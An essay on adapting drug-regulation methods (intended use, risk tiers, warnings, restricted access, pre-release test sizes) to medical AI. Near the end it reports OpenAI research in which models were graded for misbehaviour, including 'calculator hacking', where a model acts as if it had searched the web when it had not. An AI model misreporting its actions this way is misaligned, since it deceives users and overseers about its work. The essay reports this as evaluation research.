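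In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid tailored advice that requires a license, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. OpenAI also states that ChatGPT Health, its separate health product, is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Many of these conversations resemble off-label use, although the term does not strictly apply because ChatGPT has no approved label.

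### Setting rates for applications

The AI Now Institute prefers to apply FDA methods to applications because it may be impossible to list every harm of a base model in advance. Developers would still have to document their base models and training data, because the people who evaluate applications need that information.

The FDA takes a similar position in its August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency as wanting to evaluate "the final user-facing device" and "not the foundation model standing alone".

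This approach suits a product with a clear job. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, describes one such product, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, a fixed protocol runs behind it, and a clinician supervises. MedTech Dive later reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both accounts could be right if UpDoc has been cleared but is not yet on sale.

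The approach is much less useful for ChatGPT, which is a finished application but nearly as general as the model underneath it. A regulator could set an acceptable failure rate for ChatGPT Health, but people could still ask the same questions in the ordinary chat window.

### Working backward from what people ask

Onitiu and colleagues think makers of medical language models work in the wrong order. They imagine a tool that helps family doctors decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms of lung cancer. The doctor uploads an X-ray and the patient's notes and types a question. But another doctor may ask the tool to rule out a lung abscess, and it will answer, which in practice extends its use from lung cancer to lung disease in general.

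Testers then discover that the tool sometimes invents symptoms of pneumonia. The maker cannot estimate how often this will happen across every question a doctor might type, so it has to rank the error by severity alone. The tool looks too dangerous to sell if the maker assumes the worst, but assuming that most invented symptoms are harmless may mean accepting errors that lead to a serious misdiagnosis. Further training can penalize obvious falsehoods, but an invented symptom may accurately describe pneumonia in a patient who doesn't have the disease. The training may also make the tool better at other lung diseases, which encourages doctors to use it for them.

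According to Onitiu and colleagues, the maker should instead start with what the model can do and settle the intended use last. Before settling it, the maker needs to find out which questions people will ask, how the wording changes the errors, and which uses meet a clinical need, and then decide which remaining errors are tolerable for which task. The maker of the lung tool might support a specific question about whether an X-ray suggests cancer but exclude open-ended questions about risk factors, which bring a wider range of answers and hazards.

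This is a sensible way to turn a broad model into a product with a list of uses, and it fits within existing law. It remains theoretical, since the lung tool is imaginary. Onitiu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on model developers giving device makers much better technical documentation.

The legal duty would not apply to a general chatbot, because EU device law covers software developed or adapted for medical purposes. OpenAI could still use the method voluntarily. It could sort a sample of health conversations into tasks, such as explaining a lab result, deciding whether to see a doctor, or checking a dose. It could then measure failures in each task and publish a list of the tasks it supports.

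ChatGPT would also have to decline the unsupported tasks reliably. The FDA's discussion paper includes this among the abilities to test, according to Innolitics. A device should stay within its scope even when a user tries to manipulate it or a long conversation drifts off topic, but it also fails if it refuses too much.

### Default limits for everything else

No list of supported tasks will cover every question, so a regulator would need a default for the rest. It could sort unlisted uses by how much is at stake and set a maximum failure rate for each tier, such as 5% for harmless information, 0.5% for answers that tell someone to act, and 1 in 20,000 for systems that take dangerous actions on their own. These figures are invented, though the last two match the earlier limits for unread notes and the overnight drug pump.

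The FDA's two risk axes, independence and severity, could be the basis for the tiers. Innolitics reports several of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, or on how to adjust an insulin dose, carries high risk, even though the software only gives advice. Software that prescribed antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep infection would rank lower in risk than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

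For a chatbot, the tier would have to depend on the question. If a user asks about a rash and then mentions chest pain, the stricter limit should apply from that point. The FDA would assess realistic conversations from beginning to end, because a chatbot can start with general information and drift into telling the user what to do. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive.

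Industry has reasonable doubts about the details. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that nobody has defined the line between informing users and directing them, so two companies could classify similar products differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices.

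The grid also does not specify failure rates. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that a maker should derive its acceptance criteria from the product's design requirements, but that the agency never discusses how to write those requirements for a generative system with varied outputs. Lenz thinks the agency should have addressed this question first.

Sorting questions into tiers will also produce errors. If software misclassifies 5% of the 10,000 dose questions as ordinary drafting, 500 will fall under a limit meant for emails.

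### When a company knows how people use its product

A regulator could also treat heavy, known use as intended use, whatever the company's terms say. American law partly rules this out. Under a 2021 rule, the FDA does not conclude that a company intends an unapproved use solely because it knows that health care providers use its product that way. This makes sense for drugs, since a company could otherwise break the law simply because doctors had found a new use for its pill.

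The reasoning is less persuasive for a chatbot. The rule covers products already lawfully marketed as drugs or devices, and their use by professionals, who can judge whether the evidence is good enough. Most people who ask ChatGPT about a symptom have no medical training. OpenAI also can't claim ignorance, because it published the figure of 230 million weekly users itself. If only 1% of them ask about a dose, that is 2.3 million people a week.

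Companies might stop looking at how people use their products. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the company behind any chatbot with more than a certain number of users to sample conversations regularly and report the main high-risk uses. Companies might also refuse all health questions. That might do little harm to people like the Oxford participants, who chose the right response about as often without a chatbot, but it could hurt people who would do nothing without one.

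A milder rule would require the company to measure failures in each heavily used high-risk task and either meet a limit or withdraw support for it. For a general chatbot, this seems more promising than relying on declared purposes, because the company can't avoid the rule by rewording its terms. Default tiers would still have to cover uses too rare or too new to measure.

### Which version did anyone test?

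A failure rate for a use still belongs to a particular system, and Carpenter and Ezell explain why an AI system is harder to define than a molecule. A company can change a model's abilities or behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on narrower data. It can add "scaffolding", software around the model that lets it use tools or work through a task in several steps. The developer can also release a new version. Some of these changes matter a great deal, but a new model with nearly the same design and training data as an old one may hardly count as new.

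The company that makes the change often did not build the model. Carpenter and Ezell note that it may have fewer resources for testing and no access to the developer's private information about the model.

Variety also makes evidence harder to combine. If 1,000 patients report side effects from a pill, the FDA can pool the reports because everyone took the same molecule. Suppose a developer supports three versions of a model, ten customers fine-tune each version, and each resulting model runs with or without tools. That makes 60 systems, and 1,000 reports spread evenly would come to about 17 per system. A regulator could pool reports from similar systems, but it would need to know which differences matter.

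A modification can change the tolerable failure rate as well as the actual one. If a hospital lets its note-drafting tool order drugs directly, a rate that was fine for drafts may be far too high for orders, even if the model makes as many mistakes as before.

### Changes a maker plans in advance

A device maker normally has to file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Because software changes often, the agency accepts a "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and how it will judge their effect on benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission. Innolitics compares this to "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". According to Covington, the first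 plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized them.

A plan must keep the device within its intended use. The maker of a lung cancer detector could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, but could not use the plan to add detection of lung abscesses. Onitiu and colleagues note that new claims or uses may likewise require a new assessment in the EU.

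These plans suit changes that the maker controls. But many medical products run on another company's model, which that company may update without asking. The FDA wants advice on how device makers could detect such changes, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. For instance, a maker could insist on a fixed version, or on notice before an update so that it can retest the product. Lenz adds that performance may drift even without a distinct change, while existing quality rules call for new checks only when the design changes.

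The FDA has also suggested voluntary "master files", in which a model developer would give the agency confidential information about a model, such as the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Filing one would not authorize the model for any use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. This division is sensible because the same facts about a model can apply to many products, while each product has its own balance of benefits and risks. The scheme's weakness is that it is voluntary, and Innolitics quotes the FDA as recognizing that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" what they know.

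### Licensing AI like a doctor

Medical schools and licensing boards examine doctors on a sample of what they need to know and then let them practice broadly, rather than approving them one disease at a time. The FDA's idea of examining devices in a similar way rests on the same reasoning, since nobody could test a device with open-ended inputs on every situation it may meet.

Bergman, who co-wrote a 2026 proposal to license clinical AI, wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The office would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard and charge developers fees to fund the work. It would draw on the bodies that accredit medical training and hospitals to set the benchmarks.

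A good exam result may reveal less about a model than it would about a person. A doctor who knows what a drug treats usually also knows when it is dangerous, but in tests by Rayeed and colleagues, larger models improved far more on indications than on contraindications. An examiner who asked mostly about indications would badly misjudge a model's knowledge of contraindications. The Chamber of Commerce also opposes broad claims of "competency", and wants evaluators to test the specific tasks a device is supposed to perform and identify where it is unreliable. The argument is sound, though the Chamber's members include companies that would have to pass the exam.

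The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, rejects the idea of an AI physician altogether in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*. In October 2026, it published a framework for AI agents. The framework's central principle, according to *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026), is that these systems must earn authority over patient care through evidence. Separately, the AMA has called for the FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk. Doctors have an interest in who may do their work, but the principle fits benefit-risk assessment well if it means authority for particular tasks. An agent that had shown it could safely renew routine prescriptions would then not be authorized to start a patient on a new drug on the strength of that evidence.

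In an article described in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, urges Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. The government would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed by RAPS supported the plan.

Gottlieb argued in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* that lawmakers meant to regulate digital health tools by their clinical use, not by how sophisticated their analysis is. He warned that treating advanced tools as devices could keep them out of the electronic records where they would be most useful. The FDA moved in that direction on January 6, 2026, when it relaxed key requirements for software that supports clinical decisions. Goodman and Morgan (2026) responded in *Medical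 AI safety research must be ramped up now* that safety research now had to keep up with the spread of such tools.

An academic medical center is well placed to set a tolerable failure rate because it knows its patients, can compare the tool with its own doctors, and can follow up on errors in its own records. But it would be judging a product it had built, so somebody outside the hospital should check its figures. The AMA's principle would apply to more products, including commercial ones, because it depends on what a system does and not on where it came from. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA has received hundreds of comments on its discussion paper, so the agency has many other proposals to consider. It has not yet decided which uses of a general chatbot, if any, would make it a medical device.

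## Contraindications, warnings and restricted access

A drug can be worth taking for most of the patients it is approved for and still be dangerous for a few. A regulator can approve such a drug with conditions that keep it away from those patients or help doctors catch the harm early. Some AI applications that would otherwise fail too often could be acceptable under similar conditions.

### The ladder of restrictions

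The FDA's measures range from a sentence on the label to limits on who may handle the drug. The AI counterparts in this table are hypothetical.

| Measure | For a drug | For a note-taking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation of use | Marks a use or group that the evidence does not support | "Not tested on consultations with children" |
| Warning or precaution | Describes a serious harm and how to avoid or watch for it | "Often leaves out doses; check them" |
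| Boxed warning | Puts the gravest risks in a box at the top of the label | A notice the doctor sees before signing each note |
| Contraindication | Names a condition in which nobody should use the drug | "Do not use to order drugs directly" |
| Restricted program | Limits the drug to certified prescribers, pharmacies or monitored patients | Only trained staff can open the tool, and a pharmacist confirms every dose |

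The last row describes the strictest form of the FDA's risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS. The FDA sometimes finds that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks only with a REMS or certain label warnings in place. The FDA treats a monitoring plan as a source of uncertainty if nobody has tested it in a trial or clinics would struggle to carry it out.

### Clozapine and isotretinoin

Doctors generally consider clozapine the most effective antipsychotic for schizophrenia, according to The Medical Letter (2025). It can help patients when other drugs have failed, and it reduces the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics do. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection, and some patients die of the infections that follow.

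Under a program that began in 2015, prescribers, pharmacies and patients all had to enroll. Doctors submitted the results of regular blood tests, and pharmacists had to verify them before dispensing the tablets. The program aimed to raise the detection share by catching falling neutrophil counts before patients became seriously ill, but it did not make neutropenia less likely.

The FDA stopped expecting people to take part in the clozapine program in February 2025 (*Information on Clozapine*, 2025) and formally ended it on June 13. In a safety communication that August (FDA, 2025), the agency explained that doctors now understood the danger better than in 1989, when clozapine came on the market. It did not claim that the drug had become safer, since 20 years of data showed that the risk was greatest in the first several months and never reached zero. The FDA's outside advisers agreed that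 patients still needed blood tests but thought the paperwork and training were no longer necessary. Patients and caregivers also told the agency that the program sometimes kept people from getting the drug. The FDA has kept the boxed warning and still advises blood tests.

A restriction therefore has its own benefit-risk balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every 10,000 people who need clozapine, the program prevents 3 deaths from infection but keeps 1,000 people off the drug. If clozapine would have prevented one suicide among every 200 of those people, the program leads to 5 suicides while preventing 3 deaths from infection. It prevents fewer than 3 once most doctors order the tests without being required to.

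Access to isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, is still restricted, but in February 2026 the FDA removed steps that mainly caused delay. According to NCPA's *FDA approves modifications to iPLEDGE REMS for isotretinoin* (2026), doctors may now let patients take pregnancy tests at home once treatment has begun. The test before treatment, which matters most, must still take place in a medical setting. A patient who misses the seven-day window for collecting a prescription can retest immediately instead of waiting. Patients who cannot become pregnant no longer have to collect their prescription within 30 days.

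### Do drug warnings work?

Most drugs have no such program, so their safety depends on doctors reading and acting on warnings. Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, estimated how drug use changed after 24 advisories in Canada, Denmark, the UK and the United States. After the 20 that did not concern the dose, prescriptions fell by about 6% on average (margin of error 1% to 11%). The four advisories about doses had no clear effect.

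More specific warnings may work better, but this is unproven. Morrow and colleagues cite an earlier review in which prescribing changed by 34% in the intended direction when regulators changed or restricted a drug's indication, compared with 11% when they asked doctors to "be aware" of a risk. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* found much stronger evidence in Scotland for the effect of a 2004 warning about dementia patients than for that of a 2009 one, and linked the difference to how regulators designed and distributed them. But in their own data, Morrow and colleagues found no significant difference between advisories with explicit prescribing advice and those without it.

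A larger problem is that doctors often respond to a regulator's advice to monitor patients by prescribing the drug less. *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey, 2012) reviewed 49 studies and found that such advice generally reduced use of the drug but produced only modest, short-lived increases in monitoring. It also found that warnings about one group of patients often affected other groups.

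The FDA's warnings about antidepressants and suicidal thoughts in young people may be the worst example of a warning that backfired. They were meant to get doctors to monitor these patients more closely. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) reviewed the 11 studies with the strongest designs, and the only one that measured monitoring found no evidence that it increased. Doctor visits for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%, according to The Hospitalist's summary. Suicide deaths and poisonings with psychiatric drugs then rose markedly. These studies cannot rule out other causes, but the timing justifies the reviewers' call for the FDA to reconsider the warnings.

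Something similar may have happened with varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications* found a 38% fall in its use among Medicaid patients. Fewer people had the side effects, but some who would have taken the drug presumably kept smoking.

### The disappearing disclaimer

The usual warning on an AI answer is a disclaimer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from several years on 500 common medical questions, asking each question three times. It counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to an average of 0.97% for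 four models from 2025. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health but 2.5% of answers about medication safety.

The baseline is weak because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper also reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images, but this doesn't match its own results. One of the four 2025 models added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, which would put the 2025 average near 10%.

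The count also left out advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a disclaimer. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave four models 227 questions from real patients in July 2025. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and the advice was stronger for more urgent cases. An AI model did most of the rating, and its ratings showed moderate to substantial agreement with doctors' ratings.

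That result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers judged that about a third of the questions needed only online advice at first, but GPT-4o told most of those patients to see a doctor. If nearly every answer includes that advice, users learn little from it about whether their own case is serious.

Bringing disclaimers back may not help. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the line that ChatGPT displays: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Participants read a misleading article on economics, with or without the line after it. The line had no significant effect on their trust in AI or their reliance on the article. A longer explanation of why AI makes errors lowered their general trust in AI, but they still relied on the article about as much. Correcting the article's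 specific claims reduced that reliance.

Telling people to be skeptical hardly does better. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, an instruction to distrust the AI and check each piece of advice improved performance in only one of four experiments. The evidence on medical advice is weaker. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers. Depending on the answer, 11% to 36% of participants rated an inaccurate answer as accurate. Disclaimers were not consistently linked to wanting a second opinion, but the researchers did not vary disclaimers independently of accuracy, so the survey can't isolate the disclaimers' effect.

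Under the break-even formula, the tolerable failure rate was 0.7% for notes that doctors check weakly, catching a third of the errors. If a disclaimer raised that share to 38%, a good result by the standards of these studies, the limit would rise only to 0.8%.

Keeping the tool out of the most dangerous consultations could raise the limit much more. Suppose 5% of consultations involve high-risk drugs, and an uncaught error causes 1,050 units of harm there and 50 elsewhere, so the average is still 100. If doctors write the notes for the high-risk consultations themselves, the limit for the other 95% rises to 1.4%.

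### What an AI contraindication might look like

A useful contraindication has to name a condition that somebody can recognize before the harm occurs. "Do not use when the answer may be wrong" fails that test. Here are four candidates:

| Do not use | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| A companion chatbot for someone with active psychosis | Users with psychosis deteriorate more often than similar patients without the chatbot, and the harm exceeds any benefit from company |
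| A small language model to decide whether a patient can safely take a drug | On realistic cases, it misses more dangers than the pharmacist or reference book it would replace |
| A note-taking tool in consultations through an interpreter | Checks against recordings find so many major errors that the notes are worse than the doctor's own |
| An agent that adjusts a drug pump overnight with nobody on duty | Tests find dangerous doses more often than about 1 in 20,000, and no separate lock stops them |

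The psychosis risk would be the hardest to establish. Reports of people whose delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot would justify investigating, but people who are becoming ill may talk to chatbots more. Researchers would need to follow similar patients with and without access, or compare the same patients before and after a developer changed the product.

Rayeed and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 did little better than guessing on contraindications. This is initial evidence about small models, but the questions were multiple-choice and the study had no human comparator.

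American drug labeling rules reserve contraindications for known hazards, not theoretical ones. AI developers should do the same. If nobody has tested a note-taking tool with interpreters, the label should list that as a limitation of use, which a hospital could remove by running the test. Calling every untested use contraindicated would make it hard to tell which uses are known to be dangerous.

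### Labels for AI

Developers already publish documents that could list contraindications. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and a team at Duke University proposed Model Facts, a one-page label for clinical tools, in 2020. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use.

| | Model card | Model Facts | Article 13 instructions |
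|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A model | One clinical tool, often in one hospital | A high-risk system |
| Main reader | Developers and researchers | Doctors and nurses | The organization that deploys it |
| Limits on use | Uses outside the intended scope | Warnings and unsuitable settings | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks |
| Failure rates | Test results, ideally by group | Performance in named groups of patients | Expected accuracy and, where appropriate, results for particular groups |
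| Required by law | Not by the original proposal | No | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest |

Model Facts is the closest to a drug label. Its example label, for a tool that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), warns doctors not to use the tool in intensive care without further evaluation, because nobody had tested it there. That warning is specific enough for a doctor to act on. A model card for a general-purpose model has to cover so many uses that its warnings tend to be general, and a person using an application built on the model may never see the card.

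Article 13 is legally binding, but it requires providers to describe risks, not to identify uses in which the harm exceeds the benefit. It also directs the information to the deployer, so a job applicant rejected by hiring software has no chance to read its instructions.

The most serious gap is that none of these labels contains the comparator, such as the share of sepsis cases that a hospital's staff miss without the tool.

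### Limits that software can enforce

An AI company could enforce many contraindications that a drug company can only print on a label, because its software can refuse a request, ask for a professional license or lock a feature until a supervisor approves it.

Companies don't always use this power, even to enforce their own rules. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, collected details of 6,233 custom medical chatbots from OpenAI's store in January 2026 and assessed 1,500 of them against OpenAI's usage policies. They classed 49.8% as violating the policies, including 54.3% of the 1,000 most popular. Human reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of the ratings they checked.

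Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each chatbot from its name, description and suggested questions, so the scores measure how builders present their chatbots, not how often the chatbots hurt anyone. Because OpenAI's policies are vague about medical advice, the researchers had to write their own criteria based on them. The sample also had a much larger share of popular chatbots than the store as a whole. Still, Ogundoyin and colleagues found that the chatbots rarely enforced a limit on diagnosis, with only five of the 1,500 refusing a diagnostic question from a medical exam.

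Stricter enforcement would block some people who should get an answer. Suppose 1,000 of a million health conversations meet a contraindication, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly refuses 2% of the other 999,000. It would block 950 dangerous conversations and 19,980 acceptable ones, or about 21 wrong refusals for each right one. The filter is worth using only if the benefit of preventing a dangerous conversation is more than about 21 times the harm of a wrong refusal.

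That could easily be true for drug doses but false for questions about a rash. The loss is also greater for people with nobody else to ask. A chatbot can reduce this loss by declining only the dangerous part of a request. For instance, it could refuse to calculate an insulin dose but still explain the signs of low blood sugar and whom to call.

Checking who is asking would reduce wrong refusals, since a pharmacist could get an answer that a teenager could not. But users would have to give up some privacy, and people with questions about HIV, abortion or suicidal thoughts might stop asking. Many builders seem unready to handle such information. Of 170 medical chatbots in the store that could connect to outside services, only 73 had a privacy policy that the researchers could open. A separate service could more safely confirm that a user is a licensed pharmacist, without passing on their name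 or seeing their questions.

### Restricted releases

The nearest parallel to a restricted drug is a model that its developer offers only to selected users. When Anthropic introduced Mythos in the spring of 2026, it gave access to a limited group of organizations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to find and repair security flaws before attackers had a similar model. President Trump's June order encourages the same kind of staged access for models with the most advanced cyber capabilities.

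As with isotretinoin, restricted access is mainly meant to protect people other than the user, in this case from deliberate misuse. The selected organizations correspond to certified prescribers. One difference is that the FDA sets and can enforce the conditions for a restricted drug, while under the June order developers choose whether to participate.

A restricted release also has drawbacks like those of the clozapine program. A small hospital without access to the model has to wait for somebody else to find the flaws in its software. The FDA ended the clozapine program after checking whether the danger had changed and whether doctors understood it and did the blood tests. A developer could decide at the start what to check before lifting its own restriction, such as how many serious flaws its partners have repaired and whether attackers can already get an equally capable model elsewhere.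 If they can, the restriction keeps the small hospital from using the model without keeping the capability from attackers.

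## How low a failure rate can testing before release show?

A developer that wants to release a product without a restriction, or to lift an existing one, has to know how often the product fails. Before release, the evidence has to come from tests. A test without failures puts only an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on how many cases the developer tried and how closely they resembled real use.

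### What drug trials can and cannot detect

The ICH E1 guideline, published in the United States as the FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), sets the international minimum for drug trials. It covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. About 1,500 people should have taken such a drug before approval, including those who took it only briefly. In the version from EMA, the European Union's drug regulator, 300 to 600 patients should usually take the drug for six months and 100 for at least a year. The six-month group should be large enough to reveal delayed harms that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients.

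Many companies do not test many more people than the minimum. The median new medicine has been tested on about 1,700 people when it is approved, or about 440 if it treats a rare disease.

Trials of this size cannot reliably detect very rare harms. Chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that went on sale in 1949, stops the bone marrow from making blood cells in roughly 1 in 30,000 patients, and many of those affected die. A company that tested it on 1,500 people would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one case, and might blame that case on something else. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, it would need about 90,000 patients.

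In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a history of drug testing written for Microsoft, Benamouzig and Carpenter explain how drug regulation came to require minimum experiments and allow a government veto. They credit scientific advances, demand for information about medicines, and political pressure after a series of crises.

AI has no equivalent of ICH E1 that sets a minimum number of test cases. Anyone writing one would first have to decide how low a failure rate the tests should be able to show.

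### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails at a true rate p. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, with 95% confidence, is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

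| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 patients who take a drug for a year | 3% |
| 300 patients who take it for six months | 1% |
| 1,500 patients in total | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| 60,000 simulated nights with a drug pump | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) |

The last row is the limit calculated earlier for an AI agent that adjusts a drug pump overnight. Showing that the agent meets this limit takes 60,000 failure-free trials (3 × 20,000), which is 40 times as many as ICH E1 requires for a drug.

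*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) provides a real example on a smaller scale. It reports on a system that uses language models to turn plain English into formal engineering designs, and a checker that sends each design back until it contains no errors. All 604 test cases ended without errors. An exact calculation puts the failure rate below 0.49%, and the rule of three gives 0.50%. The paper limits that claim to the mix of cases and models tested.

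If the test produces failures, the developer needs more cases. The upper limit is about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two, so meeting the pump's limit would take about 95,000 cases with one failure or 126,000 with two.

Requiring a perfect score can also reject products that are safe enough. A pump agent that failed once in 60,000 nights would be three times as safe as necessary, but it would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a 60,000-case test. A regulator could instead use about 210,000 cases and allow up to five failures. This would give almost the same assurance, and that agent would pass 86% of the time.

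The developer can't repeat the test until the product passes. A product with a failure rate right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so after 14 attempts it would probably have passed at least once. Rerunning the same cases after fixing the failures also proves little, because the developer has now adjusted the product to those cases.

### Why clean trials are cheap for AI

A drug trial needs people willing to take the drug, staff to look after them, and enough time for harms to appear. A larger budget can't shorten a year of treatment. Testing a drug on 60,000 people could also injure some of them.

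A developer can run 60,000 simulated nights in parallel without putting anyone at risk. If each night costs 10 cents (an invented figure), the whole test costs $6,000. The developer can also repeat it after every update.

Judging test results can take far longer than producing them. Software can recognize a dangerous pump dose by comparing it with a fixed maximum, but if a pharmacist had to spend five minutes on each case, 60,000 cases would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Checking consultation notes against recordings would take even longer.

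Developers often use another AI model to judge the test results, and any failures it misses weaken the evidence. If the judge misses a third of the failures, 60,000 apparently clean cases provide only as much evidence as 40,000 judged without error, and the developer needs 90,000 to support the same claim. Somebody therefore has to measure how often the judge misses failures, preferably by testing it on planted ones.

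### When test cases do not resemble real ones

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real use. Suppose the pump agent gives a dangerous dose on 1 in 100,000 ordinary nights, but on 1 in 1,000 nights when the patient's kidneys are failing. If 1% of the simulated patients have kidney failure, the overall rate is about 1 in 50,000 and the agent meets its limit. In a hospital where 10% of patients have it, the rate is about 1 in 9,200, more than twice the limit. Simulating more nights with the same mix of patients would make the developer more confident in the 1 in 50,000 figure, which is wrong for that hospital.

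AI developers often choose test questions because they are difficult or dangerous. This helps them find failures, but it is a poor way to estimate how common those failures are. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried a more representative method at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying information, and deleted everything after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and an AI grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing hateful content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. After the release, the researchers ran the same check on real traffic to test their predictions.

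Among types of misbehavior whose real rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's set of difficult prompts. It was less good at predicting the rates themselves, and for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not to changes in what users asked. This is a bad sign for testing agents, because a simulation has to imitate the files, websites and other software they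 depend on. In a separate experiment with OpenAI's coding agent, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate those tools. When that model had a copy of the relevant code, records of earlier tool use and read-only network access, an AI judge could no longer tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

The researchers calculated that a sample of about 700,000 real conversations would let them reliably notice a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred in at least 3 in 100,000 replies. The rule of three would give a lower limit of about 1 in 230,000, but it applies to a failure that the tester is already looking for. The team assumed that the audit would have to encounter an unfamiliar failure at least ten times to notice it. They also acknowledged that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

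Because outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 when they used the company's own recent data. This is accurate enough for an independent auditor to identify large problems, at least in ordinary chat.

### Sixty thousand runs of one model

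The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. A developer might reach 60,000 trials by running each of 600 patient scenarios 100 times. If the agent always handles a given scenario the same way, the developer has tested only 600 cases, and the upper limit is 1 in 200.

Most models vary somewhat from run to run, so the truth lies in between. Survey statisticians use the formula

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

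where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 runs per scenario and ρ = 0.5, the 60,000 runs are worth about 1,200 independent cases, and the limit is roughly 1 in 400.

AI failures tend to cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on a huge number of variations of school math problems and found that they failed disproportionately often on a small set of inputs. Testers who know where failures cluster can test those inputs more heavily, then correct the estimate for the extra testing. The paper used this method to estimate error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of about 1% of the estimate.

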